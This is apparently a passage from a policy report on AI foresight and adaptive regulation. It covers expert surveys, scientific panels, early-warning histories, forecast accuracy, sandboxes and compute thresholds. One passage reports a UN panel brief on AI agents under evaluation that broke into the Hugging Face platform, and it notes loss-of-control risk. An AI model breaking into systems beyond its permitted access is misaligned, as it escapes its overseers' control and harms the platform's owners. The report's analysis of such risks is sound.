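| Trend analysis | Measurements taken over time | Find a pattern and extend it | A projection that holds if the pattern continues |

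Scenarios are perhaps the easiest to misunderstand, because they look like forecasts. Officials considering a licence for frontier AI developers, for example, might choose two things they cannot predict: whether AI progress speeds up or slows down, and whether the best models stay with a few companies or spread as files anyone can download. Combining the two gives four futures, and the officials write a short story about each.

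They then test the licence in all four futures. It works reasonably well at either speed while a few companies hold the best models. It fails once the models spread, because most users can then use them without going through a licensed company. Better computer security for hospitals would help in all four futures, so the officials can start on that immediately. They can also agree on a warning sign, such as downloadable models coming within three months of the best private ones, and decide in advance who will reopen the plan if it appears. Agreeing on this early saves time later, even though nobody has predicted which future will occur.

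The methods work better together. METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete are a trend analysis, but trend analysis alone doesn't explain why a trend should continue. An expert survey can collect reasons, and scenarios can cover the possibility that the experts are wrong.

Since July 2023, an OECD expert group on AI futures has used a literature review, expert discussions and public engagement to gather 21 possible benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy responses, and has picked priorities from them. One priority risk is that governance fails to keep up with AI. The priority responses include clearer liability rules and more safety research. These responses are sensible, but a minister would still need to know which law to change, by when, and at what cost.

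### A Policy Delphi, step by step

The Delphi method is a more structured kind of expert survey. In its usual form, organisers send experts a questionnaire, show them the group's anonymous answers, and ask again. The experts can revise their views without having to defend them in front of colleagues, and the group often moves towards agreement. A Policy Delphi is instead meant to show the range of opinion on a question with no single correct answer, such as what a government should do.

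Ojanen and colleagues ran a two-round survey on European AI governance in mid-2024. They tested their questions on a group of experts in Brussels in October 2023, and the following April they invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and the EU institutions. Twenty-two people answered the first questionnaire and nineteen answered the second. Twelve of them answered both, so 29 people took part in total.

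The first round had 18 questions. Some asked people to rate a statement about the future from one to five, both for how likely it was and for how desirable. Every question had space for people to explain their answers. The researchers grouped the written comments by theme and compared them with the scores, then wrote 12 more questions for the second round, mostly about particular policies. They counted a result as high consensus if more than 80% of the answers fell in two neighbouring categories.

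The separate ratings of likelihood and desirability were the most useful part of the design. In the first round, 81% of experts thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation, and 86% called this undesirable. For robust global governance by the end of the decade, 86% wanted it but only 28% thought it likely. With only one of these ratings, global governance would have looked like either an obvious priority or a waste of time. With both, policymakers can see that the obstacle is feasibility and ask what causes it.

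In the second round, eighteen people rated the importance of six options for keeping the AI Act up to date. Enough money and staff for enforcement came first, averaging about 4.4 out of 5. The power to update the rules through secondary legislation came next at 3.9, and regulatory sandboxes came last at 3.4. Several participants had seen weak enforcement of the EU's data protection law, and one wrote that Europe needs "very competent authorities that can both enforce and advise".

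The 81% represents 18 out of 22 people, so one person changing their answer would move it by almost five points. Only about one in seven of those invited took part in either round, and people worried about AI may have been more willing to answer.

Only two people from industry took part in the first round, and one in the second. Ojanen and colleagues accept that this may have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation. They think it matters less for the finding on enforcement, because companies also want legal certainty. That is plausible, but Perset and colleagues list reduced legal uncertainty as a benefit of sandboxes too, and companies are the ones that would use them. A panel with one industry member can't settle how enforcement and sandboxes compare. The five policymakers in the second round may also have had an interest in larger enforcement budgets.

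The study also left out most of the feedback that defines a Delphi, which makes it closer to two linked surveys. Second-round participants saw only general findings from the first round, and seven of the nineteen were new. This widened the range of views, but the researchers could not observe whether good arguments changed anyone's mind. The results are good evidence that informed people saw enforcement as a neglected problem, but they don't reliably show exactly how experts in general would rank the options.

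### Two standing scientific bodies

A survey from mid-2024 cannot cover later models, so governments have set up bodies that review the evidence repeatedly.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about a hundred experts contribute. About thirty countries and several international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before an international AI summit. The report reviews published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how well the available safeguards work, but it does not recommend policies.

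The second body is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members, who do not represent their countries. Bengio chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel publishes an annual report and shorter briefs on urgent subjects.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on the economy, human rights and children. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also warns that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but may lose the chance to act if they wait for it to become clear. This restates Collingridge's dilemma with the backing of a body that the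 General Assembly appointed. The warning is a reason to prepare early, but it does not establish how much evidence a government needs before taking a costly measure.

The first brief followed on 21 September and dealt with how AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat that uncertainty as evidence of safety.

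Two months is very fast for an international scientific body. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compares the UN's AI panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete each round of reports. Governments help choose its questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers. The AI panel has none of these steps, and its briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. It released an unedited version of the September brief so that world leaders would have it during their yearly meeting in New York.

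The AI panel's speed and independence have drawbacks. Governments can dismiss its findings more easily than the IPCC's, because they approve the IPCC's summaries but nothing that the AI panel writes. Oweke reports that developing countries wanted governments to have more influence over the panel, while richer countries firmly opposed this. Independence from industry had wide support, yet four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. They may know things about AI that outsiders don't, but they have a conflict of interest when the panel assesses their employers' products. The resolution that created the panel did not specify how the panel should settle its rules of procedure.

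### Where the findings go

The panel's reports go to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting where governments discuss AI. Delegates then take what they learn back to their ministries, which may propose a law or change how they enforce an existing one. The International AI Safety Report reaches governments in a similar way, through the AI summits.

The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, five days after the panel published its preliminary report. Governments had little time to change their positions in response, because doing so usually requires agreement between several ministries. The next annual report is due to inform a second meeting in May 2027.

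No government has to respond to either body. Aviation has a stronger arrangement under Annex 13, which requires a country that receives a safety recommendation after a crash to reply within ninety days, saying what it will do or why it won't act. A similar duty for AI would leave decisions with elected governments and show which warnings they had considered.

Foresight can also reach a government at the wrong time. In the National Academy of Public Administration's *Can we finally link foresight to policy*, Fuerth explains that a newly elected president's team is busy turning campaign promises into plans. The team's mood is one of "certitude and determination", so it is a bad time to ask whether its assumptions about the future are mistaken. Fuerth and Faber propose assigning some officials to carry findings between foresight staff and policymakers, and having agencies choose in advance which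 indicators will trigger a review.

Many anticipatory governance projects end before they create a whole system of governance. In *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, Verma and Williams (2025) note that work on self-driving cars, solar geoengineering and carbon sequestration consisted of one-off public engagement exercises. They propose a permanent observatory for AI in nuclear energy. They point out that engineers at Fukushima fixed the height of the seawall and the position of the emergency generators before construction began, and that those choices made the accident worse decades later. Companies and researchers are now making similar early choices about AI in reactor design and operation, often without recording them.

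Some of Ojanen's experts suggested a more direct link, in which the EU's AI Office would have both a mandate for horizon scanning and the resources to enforce the AI Act. The people who noticed a problem would then work beside the people who could investigate it. But an enforcement office may look mainly for problems its own law already covers, and an outside panel is more likely to notice the others.

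## How good have early warnings and forecasts been?

The best-documented early warnings concern industrial chemicals. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes about hazards that governments mostly controlled late, if at all. The first, from 2001, contained fourteen case studies, including one on asbestos. The second added studies of leaded petrol, the pesticide DDT and mercury poisoning in Minamata, Japan, among many others.

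Editors at the agency, an EU body, chose the cases deliberately rather than at random, with help from an advisory board, the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health. They then commissioned authors who already knew each case well and gave them the same seven questions. Contributors to the first volume had to judge past decisions by the "spirit of the times" and not by hindsight, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

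The agency gives no average gap between warning and action, and the gaps vary a lot:

| Hazard | Early warning | Action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in Britain | 1898: a factory inspector reports harm from the dust | 1999: the government bans the last type | About 100 years |
| Lead in petrol | 1925: experts warn of health effects at a US hearing | 1970s: phase-out begins | About 50 years |
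| Mercury at Minamata | 1956: officials identify the disease and link it to factory waste | 1968: the factory stops using the process | 12 years |
| CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer | 1974: two chemists publish the theory | 1987: governments sign the Montreal Protocol | 13 years |

The length of each delay between warning and action depends on which warning and which action one counts. Britain regulated some asbestos work in 1931, and almost nobody outside industry studied leaded petrol for several decades after 1925. But the delays are long even when measured between the dates that make them shortest. CFCs are one of the better outcomes. Slides from CHE (2013), a network on health and the environment, cite a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract.

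### Not knowing and not acting

At Minamata, the government acted late both because some of the harm was unknown and because it failed to act on the harm it knew about. After officials linked the disease to the factory's waste in 1956, the government put industrial growth first and neither stopped the discharge nor banned people from eating the fish. Chisso, the company responsible, obstructed research. Doctors at first missed the damage to unborn children because they believed that methylmercury could not cross the placenta. Better foresight might have protected those children, but it would have done little for the people still eating the fish in 1957, who needed a government willing to confront a large manufacturer.

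Most of the agency's cases resemble the fish case more than the placenta case. The experts who warned about leaded petrol in 1925 could name an alcohol additive that worked equally well. In the late 1960s and 1970s, water companies in New England laid more than 700 miles of pipe with a plastic lining made using the solvent PCE. Doctors had once used PCE to treat hookworm, so its side effects were in the medical literature, but nobody found it leaking into the water until 1976.

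According to the preface to the 2001 volume, quoted in the European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision‑making*, "the absence of political will" mattered more in these histories than a lack of trusted information. The agency's *More or less precaution?* blames companies that would bear the short-term costs, and scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm.

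If that diagnosis is right, more foresight would have fixed only a small part of the problem. The cases are evidence for arrangements that make warnings harder to ignore, such as aviation's duty to reply to safety recommendations.

### How many warnings were false?

Famous disasters are hard to learn from because researchers usually start with the harm and then look for the warning. Someone will have worried about almost any large disaster beforehand. A regulator has to start with a warning, without knowing whether harm will follow.

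The share of disasters that were preceded by a warning can be very different from the share of warnings that proved correct. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 new products will cause serious harm, and that people warn about 18 of these and about 98 of the 980 harmless ones. A historian of the disasters would find that 90% of them came with a warning. A regulator would receive 116 warnings, of which only 18, or about 16%, were correct. Studies of disasters alone cannot reveal the second percentage, because they leave out the 98 false alarms.

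Acting on the warnings may still be justified. If a precaution would fully prevent the harm, acting on all 116 warnings is worthwhile on average when the harm costs more than about 6.4 times as much as the precaution (116 divided by 18). A cheap precaution against a deadly product easily meets this threshold, but banning a useful product over a minor risk may not.

The agency knew that its cases were one-sided. For the first volume, it looked for examples of precautions that had later proved unnecessary, but found none it thought strong enough to include. For the second, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 alleged cases of such precautions in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had gathered these cases in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* by searching the literature and interviewing experts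 on regulation.

Only four of the 88 were confirmed as cases where a government regulated a risk that turned out not to justify regulation: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and southern corn leaf blight. Most of the others were real risks, risks that were still uncertain, alarms that had never led to regulation, or cases where reducing one risk had increased another. The harm in the four cases was mainly economic, but the response to swine flu also led to some deaths.

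Four out of 88 is about 5%. Someone had already called all 88 cases false alarms, so this figure mainly shows that such accusations are often weak. It does not measure the share of all warnings that prove false. In the invented example above, alarms that no government acted on would not count as regulatory false alarms, although investigating them takes time and money.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomes the attempt to count false alarms but argues that the sorting labels many highly uncertain risks as "real" on questionable criteria. The objection is serious because reclassifying even a few uncertain cases as false alarms would greatly increase the total of four. Hansen and Tickner make a good case that critics exaggerate false alarms. Their stronger conclusion, that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, needs a sample drawn from warnings,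 which nobody in this debate has.

### Advising a legislature

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972, was a more deliberate attempt to look ahead. It had no regulatory power and answered to a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. It produced about 750 reports, often with advice from outside panels. By the end, it cost a little over $20 million a year.

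In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter wrote one of OTA's best-known papers, on President Reagan's plan to shield the United States from nuclear missiles. He concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence was too unlikely to guide public expectations or national policy. The Defense Department asked OTA to withdraw the paper, but OTA had outside experts review it and stood by it. Carter's assessment was right, as nobody built such a defence, but Congress continued to fund the programme, which spent roughly $30 billion over a decade.

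OTA may have had more influence on lie detector policy. In 1983 it reported little scientific evidence for using the tests to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from doing so. Trade unions had also campaigned against the tests, so it is hard to say how much the report contributed. The report gave legislators a technical answer to a question they were already debating, which is easier than giving them an unwelcome warning.

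In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress cut funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and the office closed. Critics said it was slow and that other bodies could do the work. An advisory office that depends on one client for its budget can disappear quickly, even if its advice is sound.

### Scientists who stopped first

In July 1974, American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared, among other things, that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next.

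They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated danger. For riskier experiments, researchers would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments would have to wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much American biology, turned these ideas into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. From 1978 it relaxed them in stages as evidence of safety grew.

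No epidemic followed, and by 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by altered bacteria. The lack of accidents doesn't show whether the precautions worked or the experiments were safe all along, as many of the biologists later came to think. If they were safe, Asilomar was a false alarm, but the burden was fairly small because NIH could loosen its rules without new legislation.

Asilomar is better evidence about how quickly rules can follow a warning. Less than two years passed between the call for a pause and binding rules, far less than any gap in the table of chemical hazards. It helped that the people who understood the risk were the people doing the work, that few companies yet had money at stake, and that NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants. The guidelines did not bind private companies, although most followed them voluntarily.

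The meeting also had a narrow agenda, and a group can respond well to the danger it chooses to discuss but remain unprepared for others. The organisers left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, and the biologists who attended could hardly represent everyone their work might affect.

### Social scientists in the laboratory

The US nanotechnology programme was the largest test of the ideas Guston and Sarewitz had proposed. A December 2003 law required the programme to consider ethical, legal and environmental concerns during research, with public input. In 2005 the National Science Foundation funded two centres to study nanotechnology's effects on society, one of them at Arizona State University under Guston.

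The centre's most unusual work took place inside laboratories. Erik Fisher, a science policy scholar, had already spent almost three years in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado. In *Midstream Modulation of Technology* (2006), Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham called the approach "midstream modulation" because it acts after research is funded but before there is a product.

A later project, Socio-Technical Integration Research, extended the method to twenty laboratory studies in ten countries. Ten doctoral students each did two studies, usually lasting twelve weeks. The student met regularly with a scientist to work through a decision the scientist was facing. They discussed what had created the choice, what the scientist was considering, which alternatives existed, and what might follow from each. For instance, a researcher choosing a catalyst for growing carbon nanotubes would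 normally compare cost and yield, and the student might ask whether toxicity or disposal mattered too.

The teams reported that such conversations had changed some experimental designs, safety practices and waste disposal methods. Scientists also became more aware of choices they had been making out of habit. These changes were modest and came without a new regulation or a halt to the research.

However, the evidence comes largely from the embedded researchers' own notes and interviews, in laboratories that had agreed to take part. The studies also ended long before anyone could tell whether a product had become safer. They show that social scientists can influence small decisions in a cooperative laboratory, but not that they could change the direction of a company competing with rivals.

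### Forecasts of AI progress

AI forecasts are easier to score, because many give a number and a date. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in areas such as AI or nuclear weapons, and others were "superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

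Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. For the actual results on three other tests, superforecasters had given chances of 9.3% in mathematics, 7.2% in general knowledge and 20.1% in reading long texts. The experts did better, with 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

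A forecaster who gives something a 10% chance isn't necessarily wrong when it happens. But if these four questions were unrelated, the superforecasters' numbers would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four results. The questions are related, since faster progress in general would raise every score, so it is fairer to count this as one large mistake that affected four answers.

The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also underestimated the cost of green hydrogen.

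Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate but still did not beat the trend method. A foresight team could therefore start with the trend line and ask anyone who departs from it to explain why.

Since 2025 the institute has run a larger panel, LEAP, which surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of the problems in a difficult coding test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's post *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a reader's comment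 on the post, the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five.

In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked experts to forecast the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, a stricter version of the METR measure. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

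Mathematics surprised people most. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. Each of these famous problems carries a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow. Some panellists had given low numbers partly because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so the 10% is not purely a judgement about AI's ability. The waiting period doesn't explain the results of a survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, described in Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In December 2024, their median date for solving a problem of this kind was about 2054.

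Todd, who is on the LEAP panel, also assessed forecasts of AI's scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Todd had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% by September. The forecast was too low partly because Todd expected scores to rise by equal steps. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so early gains look smaller than they are.

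Not all forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, most of whom expected very fast progress. Many were junior AI professionals who had found the survey through a newsletter or social media.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
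| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The group predicted most benchmark results well but did worse on events outside the laboratory. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. Regulators care more about such events than about test scores, but forecasters have less data to extrapolate from.

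The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, erred in the opposite direction. It described AI taking over AI research and becoming far more capable than people within a few years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The pair later raised the estimate to about 75%, which means the progress predicted for one year would take sixteen months. That error is much smaller than the AI researchers' 28-year error on the Millennium problems, but the scenario's predictions for later years may still be wrong.

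Forecasting can be useful even though AI forecasts have been poor. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, a study of about a million forecasts on four platforms found that predictions generally matched how often events occurred, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Good short-term forecasters may also not be good guides to the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 questions was almost unrelated to how likely they thought a long-term catastrophe was.

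The wording of a forecast can also mislead policymakers. LEAP's first results seemed to give a 23% probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A critic commenting on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that panellists had actually predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario best matched events, and the institute corrected its report.

AI may at least make forecasting cheaper. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several models statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems, but not by a statistically significant margin. A government could soon afford to ask thousands of forecasting questions every month, though someone would still have to come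 up with the right questions.

### The model missing from the draft

Foresight can fail because nobody asks the right question. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act left out general-purpose models because it sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, and these models have no single purpose. OpenAI had already given outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, ten months before the Commission published its proposal.

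Legislators had noticed the gap in the EU's AI Act before ChatGPT was released. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the Council of member states, proposed a provision on general-purpose AI that would have left most such systems outside the Act's duties. France proposed stricter rules in May 2022, and the Council adopted its position in December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. The Parliament added duties for these models in June 2023, and the two institutions agreed on a full set of rules that December.

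The Commission's mistake was mostly a failure to foresee, or at least to see how important an existing product would become. Officials were then slow to act on a problem they could already describe. ChatGPT seems to have added more urgency than information. To avoid the original gap, the Commission needed to ask what would happen to its categories if a single model could do many different jobs, which did not require predicting a popular chatbot.

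### Does imagining the future distract from the present?

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued that exercises of this kind often go wrong. He criticised a common pattern of argument in the ethics of nanotechnology. It starts with a claim such as "if brain implants could one day make people far more intelligent, society would face a deep divide". The "if" then disappears, and readers debate who should get the implants as though engineers were about to deliver them. Ethical attention is scarce, Nordmann argued, so people who give it to implausible futures have less for problems that already exist.

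The criticism is partly right. Describing an event's consequences in detail doesn't make the event likely, and a company may benefit when critics take its boldest promises for granted. But calling a future incredible is also a forecast, and it can be wrong. In 2022 most superforecasters would have considered an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 almost incredible.

Hoes and Gilardi partly tested the claim that warnings about AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public concern, but weaker evidence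 about officials and researchers, who have fixed budgets and limited time.

Guston replied to this kind of criticism in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* by comparing anticipation to exercise, which makes people stronger even though they don't know what heavy object they will one day have to lift. Workshop participants use the futures they discuss as practice and don't need to believe in any of them.

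This answers the charge of false prediction, but it still requires some prediction, because someone has to choose which futures to practise. A team that rehearses only for brain implants may be no better prepared for a chatbot. Readiness is also harder to score than a forecast. A fair test would compare how quickly prepared and unprepared authorities respond to the same surprise. The laboratory studies, which lasted about twelve weeks each, were not designed to measure that.

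## Can rules be written to change with the technology?

A government that spots a problem early still has to change its rules, which can take years. An adaptive rule shortens this step by including a way to revise it. Lawmakers have five main devices for making rules adaptive, which differ in what triggers them and in what happens if everyone is too busy or too divided to act.

| Device | What sets it off | If nobody acts |
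|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | A date in the law | The old rule stays |
| Expiry date | A date in the law | The rule lapses |
| Delegated power to amend | An agency decides that the facts have changed | The old rule stays |
| Regulatory sandbox | A firm applies and the regulator accepts it | The special terms end with the test |
| Measured condition | A number, such as training compute, crosses a line | The new duty starts |

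The default matters because it determines which side has to win a vote. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because its supporters could not get it renewed. Sixteen of the surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 also had an expiry date, but Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. An expiry date forces a decision but does not ensure that it is well informed, and when a safety rule expires, the people who want to keep the protection are the ones who have to win the vote.

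Delegated power is faster because the legislature doesn't have to pass a new law. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 lets the European Commission change the computing power threshold at which general-purpose models face the strictest duties. A change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission had no such power over the start date of the high-risk duties, so postponing them took a new regulation, the Digital Omnibus.

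### Most promised reviews never happen

Governments often promise to revisit old rules. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that did so, mostly in environment, health and safety. They collected 32 initiatives from a lawyers' report, government-wide orders, and conversations with officials and others. Five met both of their criteria, which were a commitment in advance to re-examine a rule from scratch and the gathering of new evidence for that purpose.

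More than half were excluded because the researchers could not confirm that anyone had carried them out, or because they did not change the substance of any rule. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers found no proof that the agencies had kept any of them. Other agencies changed rules without collecting evidence. The road safety agency published a series of studies on how well its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case where it had used the studies to adjust a rule.

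The survey's figure of five out of 32 is good evidence that a review clause alone achieves little. But the survey was informal, covered one country and is now sixteen years old, so the figure isn't a general success rate for adaptive rules.

The best of the five was the Environmental Protection Agency's programme for setting air pollution limits. Congress requires the agency to review each limit every five years. The agency's researchers summarise the latest science on a pollutant, an outside committee checks the summary, and policy officials then consider whether to recommend a new limit. Early rules on airborne particles targeted visible smoke. When studies linked the worst health effects to smaller particles, the agency switched to particles under 10 micrometres across and later to those under 2.5. Congress also paid for ten years of research, timed so that the reviews could use the results.

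Even in this programme, the agency missed its five-year deadlines, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed.

McCray and colleagues noticed outsiders imposed the reviews in the most prominent cases. Congress designed the air programme, and in 1975 it made the country's accident investigators independent of the aviation regulator. In all five programmes, one group assessed the evidence and a separate group decided whether to change the rule. An agency that reviews its own decision may have to admit a mistake, so this separation is probably worth copying for AI.

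Some regulators plan revisions to a product's rules before it goes on sale. In a talk on medicines, *Lessons of the Past*, Oye (2016) described "adaptive licensing", in which a regulator approves a drug earlier than usual, but conditionally and only for patients likely to gain more than they risk. Doctors then record these patients' outcomes in registries and electronic health records, and the regulator changes the label or licence as results come in. This requires tracking the people who use the product, which is much harder with a chatbot that anyone can open in a browser.

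### What sandboxes have and haven't shown

A regulatory sandbox lets a regulator learn about a product before deciding how to treat it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first one in 2015, for companies that use new technology in finance. A firm must show that its product is new and would benefit British consumers. The FCA then assigns the firm a case officer, who helps it understand the rules and design a test. The firm tries the product on a limited number of customers for six months, under supervision, and submits a report. It can then apply for permanent authorisation.

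Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, studied the first five groups of firms to enter the FCA's regulatory sandbox. The FCA had accepted 118 of 375 applicants. The researchers compared firms that had entered with firms that would enter later, since both had passed the same selection. A comparison with rejected firms would have been misleading because the FCA presumably picked the better applicants, and the FCA does not publish the names of those it rejects.

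Firms that entered the sandbox raised 15% more capital over the next two years, or about $700,000, and their probability of raising any capital increased by 50%. A second comparison, with similar firms that never entered, gave almost the same increase. In that comparison, 75% of sandbox firms were still operating at the time of the study, against 60% of the others.

The sandbox seems to have worked partly by reassuring investors. The gains were larger for small and young firms, which investors know less about, and smaller for firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law. But entry was not random, and a firm might have put off raising money until the FCA accepted it, which would make the later increase look bigger. A second study, *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022), reports benefits beyond the participants (positive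 externalities).

None of this is evidence that the products were safe. A firm can make money for its investors while harming its customers, for example by lending in ways that trap people in debt. Cornelli and colleagues say that the sandbox was too new for them to evaluate its effects on consumers. To do that, someone would have to compare complaints, customer losses and enforcement actions at sandbox firms with those at similar firms outside the sandbox.

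A small test can also miss serious harm. Suppose a product badly harms one customer in 1,000 and a firm tests it on 200 people. The chance that nobody in the test is harmed is 0.999^200, or about 82%. A six-month test would also miss any harm that takes longer to appear, however many people took part. The AI Act requires EU member states to provide sandboxes for AI, but a developer may replace the tested model soon after the test. Sandboxes may still teach regulators a lot about how a technology works, but the British studies measured benefits to the industry.

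### A line drawn in computing power

Compute thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations, such as single multiplications, used to train a model. The AI Act sets the threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models at 10^25 operations. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses 10^26, which is a hundred million billion billion.

Lawmakers like to measure a model by the computing used to train it because a developer can estimate that before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. The drawback is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

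Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k log F + b

k measures how much a model gains from extra compute, and b measures the quality of its algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The central values were 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which gives a factor of about six.

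At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^26 / 6^t after t years:

| Efficiency gain per year | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

The table covers the range Ho and colleagues found, from no gain to 50-fold. They could estimate k from only three families of models, all from Meta's Llama series, and one gave a much higher rate than the other two. The true rate may also differ between small and large training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about threefold a year.

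Lowering a compute threshold keeps it current for less time than it might seem. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, cutting the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 offsets about 15 months of progress (log 10 / log 6 = 1.29 years). At threefold a year, it offsets about 25 months. If the threshold were reviewed every five years, as American air pollution standards are, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of almost 7,800 between reviews at the sixfold rate.

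The price falls even faster, because chips also improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the yearly gain in computing per dollar at about 1.3-fold. Together with a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, that would reduce the cost of a $100 million training run to about $1.6 million in two years. Thousands of organisations could then afford to build a model that only a few large companies could build at first.

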